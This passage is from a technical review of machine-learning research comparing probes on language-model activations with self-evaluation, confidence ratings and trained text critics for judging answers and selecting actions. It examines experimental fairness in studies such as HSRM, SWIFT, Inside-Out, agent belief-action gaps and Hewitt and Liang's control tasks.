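The experiment shows that the probe saves tokens, but asking the model might have worked as well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness and fail to exploit it, but they compared the probe only with the fixed rule. They could also have tested asking the model at each intermediate answer whether it was right, or stopping once the same answer appeared twice. The AUROC also pools answers to different problems, so part of it may come from the probe detecting how hard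 a problem is.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with stated confidence on the same 3,020 forecasts by an 8-billion-parameter model. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right only 44% of the time. However, the probe was trained on labelled outcomes. A correction curve fitted to the same labels would turn 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44, which would remove much of the error without using activations. The difference in calibration is therefore poor evidence that the activations contain more information than the stated probabilities.

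Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five model variants arithmetic problems with several steps and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98. The models' stated confidence took only two values, and answers were wrong about equally often at both. But the probe was no better than stated confidence at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53, close to chance. It had learned to detect errors in the context rather than to estimate value.

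They also used the probe to choose among continuations. When it detected an error, they sampled four and kept the one with the lowest error score. This corrected four answers for each of two models, but made one correct answer wrong for the second. These numbers are too small to show whether the gains came from the probe's selection or from chance in resampling, and they never asked the model to choose among the same continuations.

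### Ranking a thousand answers

The best test of a probe against self-evaluation is in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). They used about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered each question about 1,000 times. If the dataset's correct answer never came up, they added it to the candidates. They measured a version of pairwise accuracy, which compares right and wrong answers to the same question.

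A linear probe beat P(True) in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average advantage over the best output-based score was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) always beat the probability of the answer. The researchers also tried asking for numeric scores on several scales, but dropped this method because it performed so poorly.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma's P(True) was 0.980 for both the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", and the wrong answer, "BMW Group". P(True) ordered five of the eight pairs correctly, while the probe ordered all eight. The measure gives no credit for ties, which lowers the score of any signal that produces many of them. With half credit, P(True) would have scored 5.5 out of 8.

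The comparison also favoured the probe because it learned from 2,000 questions, each with a labelled right answer and a labelled wrong one, whereas P(True) used no labels. The researchers could have used those labels to choose the wording of the question or to fine-tune the model as a judge. They had already sampled a thousand answers, so they could also have shown the model some of its other answers first, as Kadavath and colleagues had done. The result shows that, in these models, a trained probe beats asking the model without using labels. Larger models may be better at judging their own answers, as they were in the 2022 experiments.

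Gekhman and colleagues then used the scores to select one answer from the samples. Averaged over the three models, the probe's choice was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for majority voting and 22.3% for the most probable answer. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%. They didn't report P(True) in this test, so we can't compare it with the probe on the task most relevant to choosing actions.

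*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) leaves a similar gap. Using 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones, then ranked multiple-choice options along the resulting direction. On ARC-Challenge, this picked the right option 61.1% of the time for a small Qwen model, compared with 41.0% for scoring each option's text separately by log-probability. Showing the model a lettered list would have been a stronger baseline, because Kadavath and colleagues had found that models' probabilities are reliable only when they see all the options before choosing.

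### What an agent reports and what it does

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent, a language model with about 20 billion parameters, saw the whole grid as text. The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also asked the agent directly about the grid, for example whether the square to its left was a wall.

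On 15 matched states, the agent's reports about neighbouring walls were always right, while probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Asking was more accurate than probing, but the walls are written in the prompt, so the model can read them again when asked. On 33 difficult states, taking the most common of ten answers about whether the key was in a neighbouring square raised accuracy from 67.4% for single answers to 97.0%. In three cases, the agent correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still tried to move that way.

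To measure how often the agent acted against its beliefs, they fitted a value function $g$ to its choices. The belief-action gap is the regret of the chosen action $a$ according to that function:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\,[g(s'_{a'})] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\,[g(s'_{a})]$$

Here $\hat q$ is the probes' estimate of the current state and $s'_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The average gap fell from 0.467 before the agent reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the probes' estimates of the state were less accurate by then. But in new states, $g$ predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The gap therefore relies on a rough model of what the agent prefers.

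A control experiment in a different grid is relevant to the second view. Okcu and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the agent's own moves from its activations, and it was 45.4% accurate. When they used the best moves as labels instead, with the same activations and training procedure, accuracy rose to 96.0%. A linear model could therefore learn from the activations which moves were best, although the agent often didn't make them.

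They then intervened on the agent's written reasoning and on its activations, though not on its reports. Adding a sentence that endorsed the agent's second-choice move changed its choice in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it preferred the first. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6%. Shifting the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the move in 20.8%. If one sentence can change the agent's choice, the reasoning behind a candidate may also sway a model asked to judge it, so researchers should test self-evaluation with and without that reasoning.

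### Confidence and the choice not to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence affects what models do. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then, in a separate step, rated their confidence on a ten-level verbal scale. Later they got the same questions with an option to abstain.

Stated confidence was worse than output probability at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it helped predict when each of the four models would abstain, even after controlling for output probability and difficulty. The two signals were moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence therefore contains information about the model's behaviour that output probability lacks.

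In Gemma 3 27B, a linear probe on the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in output probability. Its AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.59, compared with 0.62 for output probability. In this case, the activations contained a lot of information about the model's confidence but little additional information about whether its answer was right.

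The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% when these activations were steered towards low confidence to 7.0% when they were steered towards high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that confidence drives the decision to abstain. However, they built the steering direction by comparing questions on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions on which it was only slightly more probable. The direction may therefore partly encode the tendency to abstain, and steering along it would then change the abstention rate whether or not it represented confidence.

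### A fair comparison

As in the comparison with output probabilities, each method should choose from the same candidates and get the same labelled data. Calibrating the model's stated confidence can't break ties between candidates, so researchers should also use the labels to select prompts, provide solved examples and fine-tune the model as a judge. If they try hundreds of layers and settings for the probe, they should put similar effort into the questions they ask the model.

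Papers should also report the compute each method uses. If a policy writes eight solutions of 500 tokens each and then spends 250 tokens checking each one, the checks take as much compute as writing four more solutions, so the fair comparison is with a probe that chooses among 12. P(True) without reasoning takes much less compute, because the model only has to process a short question after each solution.

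A signal that does well alone may still add little to other signals. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 for one model on medical questions, but adding it to a score computed from the model's written reasoning raised that score's AUROC by only 0.002. For another model on a general exam, the gain was 0.112. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) instead added activations to a combination of output signals, which raised AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060 for two models on multiple-choice questions, and by 0.004 or less on a task where the output signals were already nearly perfect.

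Comparing P(True) with two probes would show where a probe's advantage over P(True) comes from. The first probe is trained on the same activations that produce P(True). The second is an ordinary value probe that reads the activations before the model is asked the P(True) question. If the first probe beats P(True), the training labels made the difference, because both use the same computation. If the first probe beats the second, the question led the model to compute something useful that wasn't readily available before.

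The remaining test compares the value probe with a model that reasons before it judges, using equal compute. If their choices differ in correctness on 10% of questions, detecting a 2-point difference in success would take about 2,000 questions. If the model did better, asking it would be a better way to choose actions than training a probe. That result wouldn't show that the policy had represented value when it proposed the candidates, because the model could have worked out the answer only when asked.

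## Whether an independently trained critic does as well

If a critic that sees only the text picks actions as well as a value probe, good selection doesn't require the policy's activations, and the probe's success is weak evidence that they hold information that is hard to get from the text. If the critic picks worse actions, the activations may hold such information, but the critic may also lack the necessary knowledge or have been trained poorly.

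A language model computes its activations from the text, so a critic that starts as a copy of the policy could reproduce any value probe by keeping the copied weights fixed and learning the probe's weighted sum. If such a critic does worse than a probe with the same text and labels, the cause must be its training. Even a clear win for the probe therefore wouldn't show that the activations contain something no critic could find. In practice, what matters is how many labels and how much compute a critic needs to match the probe.

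### Changing one thing at a time

A value probe and a critic usually differ in four ways at once, so a fair test has to hold three of them fixed.

| What differs | Value probe | Typical critic | How to match them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The policy's activations, which reflect everything it has read so far | The text or image of the state and the candidate | Give the critic all the text the policy had read |
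| Pretrained knowledge | Everything the policy learned in training | None, or that of another model | Start the critic from the policy or a similar model |
| Size | Usually thousands to a few million trainable numbers | Millions to billions | Try several sizes of each |
| Training labels | Outcomes of this policy's own attempts | Often human ratings or other models' attempts | Use the same examples, labels and loss |

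A probe can outperform a text classifier partly because the two received different inputs, and this is easy to miss. Yuan and colleagues found that a probe on activations from the first step of a solution predicted success with an AUROC of 0.787. A classifier that used word counts from the same step scored 0.197 lower, and they concluded that the activations held information absent from the text. But the policy had also processed the question by then, while the classifier received only the step, so some of the gap could come from information about the question's difficulty.

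A similar problem affects *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, probes predicted its decision only modestly better than a classifier that used word counts from the prompt. After it reasoned, the probes did much better than the classifier, which still used only the prompt. The result shows that reasoning adds information about the decision, but a classifier given the reasoning text might have found that information too.

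*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares a probe with a word-count model on properly matched inputs. It tests ways to predict when a safety classifier will disagree with the policy of the company that uses it. A probe on the classifier's activations caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, depending on the classifier and dataset. The word-count model, given the same text, labels and data splits, caught 7% to 56% and was at least 21.6 percentage points behind the probe in all six cases. Simple word counts therefore don't always do as well as a probe. But they don't capture what the words mean, so this result doesn't show how well a pretrained model reading the same text would do.

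The design of the model that reads the input also matters. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), a small standard network predicted a model's final answer from its activations with 58.6% accuracy, or 61.8% when given the full prefix. A reader designed for the task reached 73.8% from the current activations alone. So when a probe does worse than a critic, the probe's design may be the reason.

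### HSRM

In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) ran one of the largest comparisons between a model that reads activations and models that read text. Their hidden-state reward model (HSRM) is a small two-layer transformer that takes the policy's final-layer activations at the end of each reasoning step and produces one score for the solution. It has about 2 million trainable parameters, far more than a linear probe but about a thousandth as many as the smallest policy they tested.

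They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and marked the final answers right or wrong. If $P$ is the set of right solutions to a problem, $N$ the set of wrong ones and $s_i$ the score of solution $i$, the loss for that problem is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

A right solution that scores 2 points above a wrong one adds 0.13 to the sum, a tie adds 0.69, and a right solution that scores 2 points below adds 2.13. Adding the same number to every score for a problem doesn't change the sum, so HSRM can't lower it by recognising hard problems. Problems with only right or only wrong solutions have no pairs to compare, so they add nothing to the sum.

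The ranking loss suits selection better than the usual loss, which trains the critic to judge separately whether each solution is right. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the ranking loss got 85.9% and the usual loss 83.9% with the same network and the same candidates. On MATH-500 the difference was only 0.3 points.

*Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the main rival, a text verifier that reads a solution and gives it an "energy", where lower is better. If the score is minus the energy, the verifier's loss is identical to HSRM's. Li and Zhu trained their own version with about 55 million parameters. By a rough count, only about 14 million of these are in its two transformer layers, and most of the rest must be in the token embedding table. It is still larger than HSRM, but the total parameter counts overstate the difference.

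The policies were four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. For each problem, a selector picked one of eight solutions. HSRM matched or beat the text verifier in 15 of the 16 combinations of policy and benchmark. It also scored higher in all six comparisons on solutions from Llama models, by 3.1 to 8.1 points on GSM8K and 3.6 to 4.5 on MATH-500.

A much larger critic did better than HSRM on the harder benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench), though HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K. The critic was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It had about 7 billion parameters and had already been trained on labelled steps of mathematics problems. Because it had both more pretrained knowledge and more detailed labels than HSRM, we can't tell which gave it the lead.

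When Li and Zhu trained HSRM only on GSM8K or MATH-500 and tested it on OlympiadBench, it again beat the 55-million-parameter verifier with every policy and came close to the larger model. So some of what it learned carries over to harder problems. All the selectors still did far worse than a perfect selector would.

### Token probabilities and length

Li and Zhu also tried rules that need no training, such as picking the solution with the highest total log-probability, the lowest average entropy or the fewest words. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly, first with the best of these rules for that case and then with HSRM.

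| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.2 / 85.6 | 92.2 / 92.6 | 94.3 / 95.0 | 95.4 / 95.8 |
| MATH-500 | 76.4 / 77.3 | 86.2 / 85.8 | 86.8 / 87.0 | 87.6 / 87.8 |
| AIME | 7.4 / 9.1 | 18.6 / 18.6 | 19.3 / 17.7 | 21.7 / 21.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.0 / 41.6 | 49.2 / 50.1 | 51.4 / 53.0 | 52.5 / 53.1 |

HSRM beat the best simple rule in 12 cases, tied in two and lost in two, with an average lead of 0.6 points. The comparison favours the simple rules, because Li and Zhu chose the best one for each case after seeing the results, and nobody would know in advance that length works for one model and entropy for another. Even so, a lead of 0.6 points is small for a method that needs thousands of labelled solutions. The AIME results are weak evidence either way, since the test had 70 problems and each is worth 1.4 points.

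The baselines also leave out majority voting, which is often the strongest way to choose among short answers. HSRM ranks solutions to the same problem only moderately well, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.54 to 0.60 on MATH-500 in the experiment that varied its size.

That experiment compared three networks with 0.40, 0.67 and 2.12 million parameters. Their accuracy never differed by more than 1.7 points, and the smallest did at least as well as the largest in five of eight cases. HSRM's results therefore don't depend on having a large network to work out correctness. The activations already represent the solution in a form that a simple model can use, as both the first and the second view predict.

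### A text reader that starts from nothing

Li and Zhu tested whether the activations themselves matter by changing the verifier's input while keeping its size and loss about the same. On GSM8K solutions by the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the verifier picked a right answer for 86.11% of problems when given only the activations from the end of each solution, and for 82.23% when given the text instead. Activations from every step and four layers gave 86.86%, and adding the text to those gave 86.23%.

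The text encoder's AUROC within problems was 0.519, so it had learned almost nothing about which solutions were right. Li and Zhu trained it from scratch on solutions to at most 500 problems, with one right-or-wrong label per solution. From these it had to learn what words and numbers mean, how arithmetic works and what a mistake looks like. The activations come from a model that had already learned most of this. The encoder's input was apparently the solution alone, and if so, it also couldn't check the solution against the question.

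The test therefore changes both the input and the pretrained knowledge, so the 3.9-point gap doesn't show which one matters. The text encoder is also a poor baseline, since the best untrained rule got 83.2% on the same benchmark and policy in the separate comparison above. Adding the encoder's text features to the activations was unlikely to help, so the combined result doesn't show that text is redundant.

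The 55-million-parameter verifier has more capacity, but it is a two-layer network with a large token table and cannot replace a pretrained model. HSRM's result of 15 out of 16 shows that activations are a much better starting point than raw tokens when labels are scarce.

### Pretrained critics

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a fair test. Its method, SWIFT, computes two weighted sums of the policy's activations at every token. One is the token's score, and the other sets how much that score counts in the average. Guo, Wu and colleagues compared SWIFT, which has fewer than 300,000 parameters, with six reward models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters that other groups had trained.

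They also fine-tuned one of the 7-billion-parameter models on the same kind of solutions that SWIFT learned from. This critic had pretrained knowledge and relevant labels, both of which HSRM's text encoder lacked. SWIFT averaged 89.0% on GSM8K across three policies and three sizes of candidate set, and the fine-tuned critic averaged 88.4%. The critic scored higher than SWIFT when the policy was Llama-3.1-8B and there were 16 or 64 candidates.

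SWIFT beat the fine-tuned critic on MATH, 57.5% to 51.1%. However, fine-tuning had raised the critic's average on MATH by only 0.1 points, compared with 3.6 points on GSM8K. A critic of that size should be able to learn something from thousands of labelled solutions, so the training may have gone wrong. Guo and colleagues also kept the critic's original loss function, which differs from SWIFT's. The result is fair evidence that a probe is easier to train well, but weaker evidence that it would beat a well-trained critic.

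In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to predict from Llama 3.1 8B's activations whether its answers were right. The trees performed about as well as two text verifiers, which were built from the same Llama model but trained on answers by other models. The table gives AUROCs.

| Benchmark | Activations | Text verifier 1 | Text verifier 2 | Log-probability | Stated confidence |
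|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| MATH500 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The activation-based verifier beat the first text verifier on four of the five benchmarks and the second on two. It trained on about 5,000 examples per benchmark, while each text verifier trained on more than 250,000. The text verifiers were at a disadvantage because they learned from other models' mistakes. All the figures pool answers to different questions, so some of the performance of both kinds of verifier may come from recognising which questions are hard. When Piotrowski and colleagues used their verifier to pick one of several answers, it did worse than majority voting once there were many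 samples. Weighting each vote by the verifier's score worked better than either method.

### The looped-model study

Kirin's single-author preprint on a looped language model gives the most detailed case of a text-based predictor eventually matching a probe. The first experiment used 599 logic questions. A probe on the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated a conclusion, predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the final answer would be right. Predicting from the probabilities of the same tokens gave an AUROC of 0.515.

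Whether the probe appears to beat text or tie with it depends on which model reads the text. Kirin trained other models to read the prompt and the same 48 tokens as text. A word counter reached 0.641, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 0.552 after light fine-tuning. DeBERTa, a pretrained text encoder that Kirin fine-tuned fully, reached 0.770. A researcher who skipped these comparisons would conclude that the activations hold a lot of information that the outputs lack.

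The tie on this first set is fragile. The model sometimes gave more than one final answer, and Kirin had graded the last. Grading the first instead changed 77 of 1,745 labels, which lowered DeBERTa's score to 0.523 and raised the probe's to 0.777. The test set has so few wrong answers (45 before the change and 29 after) that a small number of labels can change the result substantially. On a second set of 1,164 questions, which used this better grading from the start, DeBERTa got 0.701 and the probe 0.683.

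Facts about the question explained much of the probe's success as well. On the second set, the activations added 0.153 to the AUROC of token probabilities alone. When the baseline also included six facts, such as prompt length and proof depth, the activations added only 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval changed with how the software ordered questions when it split the data, and it excluded zero in 16 of 31 orderings. One of the six facts was which option was correct, so the baseline is useful as a control, but people couldn't use it on new questions.

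A word counter, which cannot assess logic, did about as well as the probe at comparing answers to the same question (75% and 74% of pairs).

Reranking finished answers gave a similar result. In the 39 groups of right and wrong answers mentioned earlier, the probe picked a right answer 34 times, and a selector that used only length and format did so 35 times. Random choice would average 23. Both did well because 34 of the groups contained an answer with no readable conclusion, and in 26 of those groups, avoiding it guaranteed a right choice.

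Kirin then built a second set in which every answer had a readable conclusion. In 32 mixed groups, the probe was right 27 times and the surface features 24 times, compared with 20.7 expected by chance. The probe's lead of 9 percentage points has an interval from −6 to 25. Judging from that interval's width, a test would need about 180 such groups to detect a lead of this size reliably.

Two attempts to repeat the within-question result were inconclusive. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics problems (interval 45% to 61%) and in 57% of 102 pairs on another version of the looped model (46% to 67%).

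The preprint also corrects errors that had inflated earlier results. In one case, Kirin had made several examples from each question and split them at random, so examples from the same question appeared in both the training and the test data. In another, a model that compared two answers was trained on them in random order, but the better answer always came first in the test, and the model had learned to favour the first position. Critics are just as vulnerable to both errors. Splitting the data by question fixes the first, and scoring each pair in both orders fixes the second.

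A third flaw had made the surface features look useless. Kirin had compressed them together with 24,576 activations, which left them with about 0.01% of the weight. A combined predictor built this way performs like the probe alone, no matter how much the surface features could have added.

### How a critic can be right 57% of the time and still help

Gao and colleagues' critic raised success in household text games from 56.9% to 70.4%, though it ordered only 57% of same-state pairs correctly. This is partly because most of its errors had little effect, as explained earlier, and partly because small gains add up over many choices.

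As the selector plays, the unaided policy's chance of success from the current state, $V^\pi(s)$, goes up or down with each action until it reaches 1 or 0. The changes must add up to the final result minus the starting chance. Averaged over games, this gives

$$\text{success}_{\text{selector}}-\text{success}_{\text{policy}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where the actions $a_t$ are the selector's and $A^\pi$ is their advantage under the unaided policy. The policy alone, with one sampled action at each step, succeeded 54.4% of the time, so the advantages had to add up to 16 points per game. In 500 other games, the policy faced an average of 16 decisions with at least two different candidates. If the selector's games were similar, its choices needed to be only about one point better than the policy's on average. One choice in a hundred that turned certain failure into certain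 success would be enough.

The critic was also more reliable when its scores for two actions were further apart. It ordered 53% of pairs correctly in the half with the smaller gaps and 71% in the quarter with the largest. It usually scored the two actions almost equally, with a median gap of 0.008.

Testing each action with only three continuations also lowers the 57%. If two actions have true rates of 55% and 45%, the better one gets the higher estimate only 63% of the time when the estimates differ. Even a perfect critic would therefore score 63% on such pairs.

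The critic scored the real result of each action, and some results are easy to judge. A selector that chose an action if it finished the task at once, and otherwise used a majority vote, succeeded 59.5% of the time. When the researchers hid newly revealed objects from the critic, it succeeded 59.1% of the time. So most of the gain came from seeing what an action uncovered, such as the contents of a cabinet, and recognising that it mattered.

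Gao and colleagues didn't compare the critic with a value probe, though their setup would make that easy. The policy and the critic are both small sets of adjustments to the same 4-billion-parameter model, so they share nearly all their pretrained knowledge. Fitting a probe to the policy's activations at the same next states would show whether the critic's own adjustments give it any advantage over the probe.

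### Critics for agents with closed models

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, show that a critic can work well without access to the activations. Their critic is a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, smaller than any of the agents it helps. To get labels, they had an agent explore many sequences of actions on each training task and recorded the average reward that followed each action. They trained the critic to prefer the action on the best path over the worst alternative at the same point.

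At every step, the agent proposed five actions and took the one the critic scored highest. On WebShop, this raised a 3.8-billion-parameter agent's average reward from 0.30 to 0.61. The same agent averaged 0.50 when it made five complete attempts and only the one with the highest true reward counted. On HotPotQA, where an agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, the critic raised the reward from 0.20 to 0.35.

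Training the same critic on labels for whole attempts instead of single steps lowered its WebShop reward from 0.61 to 0.50. If a probe trained on single steps beats a critic trained on whole attempts, the difference in labels could account for its entire lead.

On new tasks, the critic ordered 83% of WebShop pairs and 67% of HotPotQA pairs correctly. These pairs are easier to order than those in the household games, where the figure was 57%, because each matches an action from the best path with the worst alternative.

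The same critic also helped agents that hadn't supplied its training data. With it, GPT-4-turbo improved from 0.58 to 0.64 on WebShop. Outside researchers couldn't have used a value probe here because they don't have access to GPT-4-turbo's activations. The result also makes it less likely that good selection in WebShop requires information private to each policy, although the gain was largest for the agent that had supplied the training data. Luo and colleagues' probe also ranked WebShop products well, but no one has tested the two methods on the same choices.

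### A value head on a robot policy

Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026), in *V-VLAPS*, used a design between a probe and a critic. They froze a robot policy and trained a small network (2.4 million parameters) on the policy's final activations to predict discounted success. The network takes the same kind of input as a probe but has the size and role of a critic's value head. A planner simulated possible movements and used the network's predictions to decide which to explore further.

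With ten minutes of search per attempt, the planner succeeded 87.4% of the time both with and without the value head. With thirty minutes, it reached 91.6% with the head and 88.4% without. Each average covers 500 attempts, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points and the 3.2-point gain could be chance. On the hardest tasks, the search often ran out of time before the first movement, and until that movement the head gave every option a value close to zero. Ren and colleagues didn't test a separate critic or a head with random weights, so the experiment can't show whether the policy's activations were needed.

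### Cost

A probe's clearest advantage is that it needs little memory or computation. HSRM takes up 4 to 7 megabytes, while the 7-billion-parameter critic takes up about 15 gigabytes and has to process every solution again. Li and Zhu estimate that the critic needs about 100,000 times as much arithmetic as HSRM. A model uses about as much arithmetic to process a token as to write one, so having the large critic score eight solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy takes about as much arithmetic as having the policy write another 36.

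Using the saved compute to sample more solutions doesn't necessarily improve accuracy much. When Li and Zhu gave HSRM 64 solutions to choose from instead of eight, its accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. The large critic may be worth the extra compute for a small policy on hard problems, but not for a large policy on easier problems, where HSRM does about as well.

Getting labels can take more work than scoring. With the smallest policy, HSRM got 83.4% on GSM8K when trained on 25 problems, about the same as the best untrained rule, and 86.2% when trained on 500. A probe works with one policy's activations, so a new policy generally needs a new probe and perhaps new labels. A critic that reads text can be moved from one agent to another, as Zhai and colleagues' critic was, so the same training can serve both.

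### What would settle it

A decisive test would compare three selectors using the same candidates, labels and ranking loss: a value probe on the frozen policy, a critic that starts as a copy of the policy and is then fine-tuned, and a critic that starts from a different pretrained model of similar size and reads the same question and candidates as text. Researchers would tune each with equal effort and repeat the comparison with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled problems, because a probe may do better than the critics with few labels and worse with many.

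If the different pretrained model picks equally good actions after training on only a few hundred problems, the policy's activations are convenient but not necessary, and the second view explains the probe's success well enough. If it still picks worse actions even with many labels, while the copy of the policy does as well as the probe, then something specific to the policy helps with selection. That could be an estimate of value, or a simpler fact such as whether the policy recalled what it needed. If the copy of the policy does better than the probe, further training can extract information that the frozen activations left out.

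Li and Zhu already have much of the material for this test: 64 graded solutions to each of 500 GSM8K problems, along with the activations. Fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-parameter policy itself to read those solutions, with the loss they already use, would replace the text encoder trained from scratch with one that starts with everything the policy has learned.

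## Control tasks and probe capacity

A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters, one weight per activation plus a constant. Fitting 1,000 examples exactly means solving 1,000 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, which is generally possible whatever the labels are. The probe would fit its training data perfectly even if a researcher replaced every outcome with a coin flip. Yes-or-no labels are even easier to fit, because the probe only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. With 8,194 examples, it can fit half of all possible yes-or-no labelings.

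A probe's capacity is the number of different labelings it can fit. If a probe can fit any labeling of its training examples, its training accuracy is uninformative. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes this point about its own probe, which had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples.

Testing on held-out examples is the usual way to guard against a probe memorizing its labels, and it works well when those examples are really new. *To See or To Please* (2026) describes a check on three vision-language models. The researchers gave random labels to 1,000 sets of activations from each model and fitted a probe at every layer. On held-out data, average accuracy was between 47.8% and 48.6%, and no layer exceeded 53%.

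Value datasets often break the condition that test examples are new. Zhang and colleagues had about 223 frames per robot attempt on average. If they had put a random 20% of frames in the test set, about 96% of those frames would have had an immediate neighbour in the training set, with nearly the same image and the same or nearly the same label. A probe that memorised attempts would then have appeared to predict success. They avoided this by keeping all attempts from the same demonstration on the same side of the split. Datasets with several candidates at one state, or several attempts at one question, have the same problem, so researchers should split them by state, question or task.

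### A random label for every word

Even with a proper split, a probe can do well by recognising something that recurs in the test data and remembering which label goes with it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, and probes that read a word's part of speech from its activations. Their control task works as follows:

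1. Take each distinct word in the vocabulary and draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags for it at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on these labels and test it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

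Hewitt and Liang made up the random tags after ELMo was trained, so ELMo can't represent them. To predict them, a probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. This is possible because each word keeps the same tag wherever it occurs. If tags were chosen at random for each occurrence, no probe could predict them in a new sentence. Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe with enough capacity can score highly on the control task.

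| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The probes are almost as accurate as one another on real tags, but those with large hidden layers are nearly as accurate on meaningless tags. Their 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, which is commonly used to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, didn't consistently help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe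 with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer helps probes that rely on word identity, because that information is easier to read there. Similarly, the layer where a value probe scores highest may just be the one where the task is easiest to recognise.

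### The case against control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has learned it. Let $S$ be the input, $R$ the activations and $T$ the property to predict. The network computes $R$ from $S$, and computation can lose information but not add any, so

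$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If different inputs always produce different activations, the two sides are equal, and this holds for an untrained network as much as for a trained one. The only thing left to estimate is how much information there is, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

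They also object to the control tasks. The ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag it saw with each word in training, and the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, because it is part of knowing a language.

Instead they propose control functions. A control function $c$ reduces the activations to some simple fact, such as which word this is. The gain is the extra information in the full activations:

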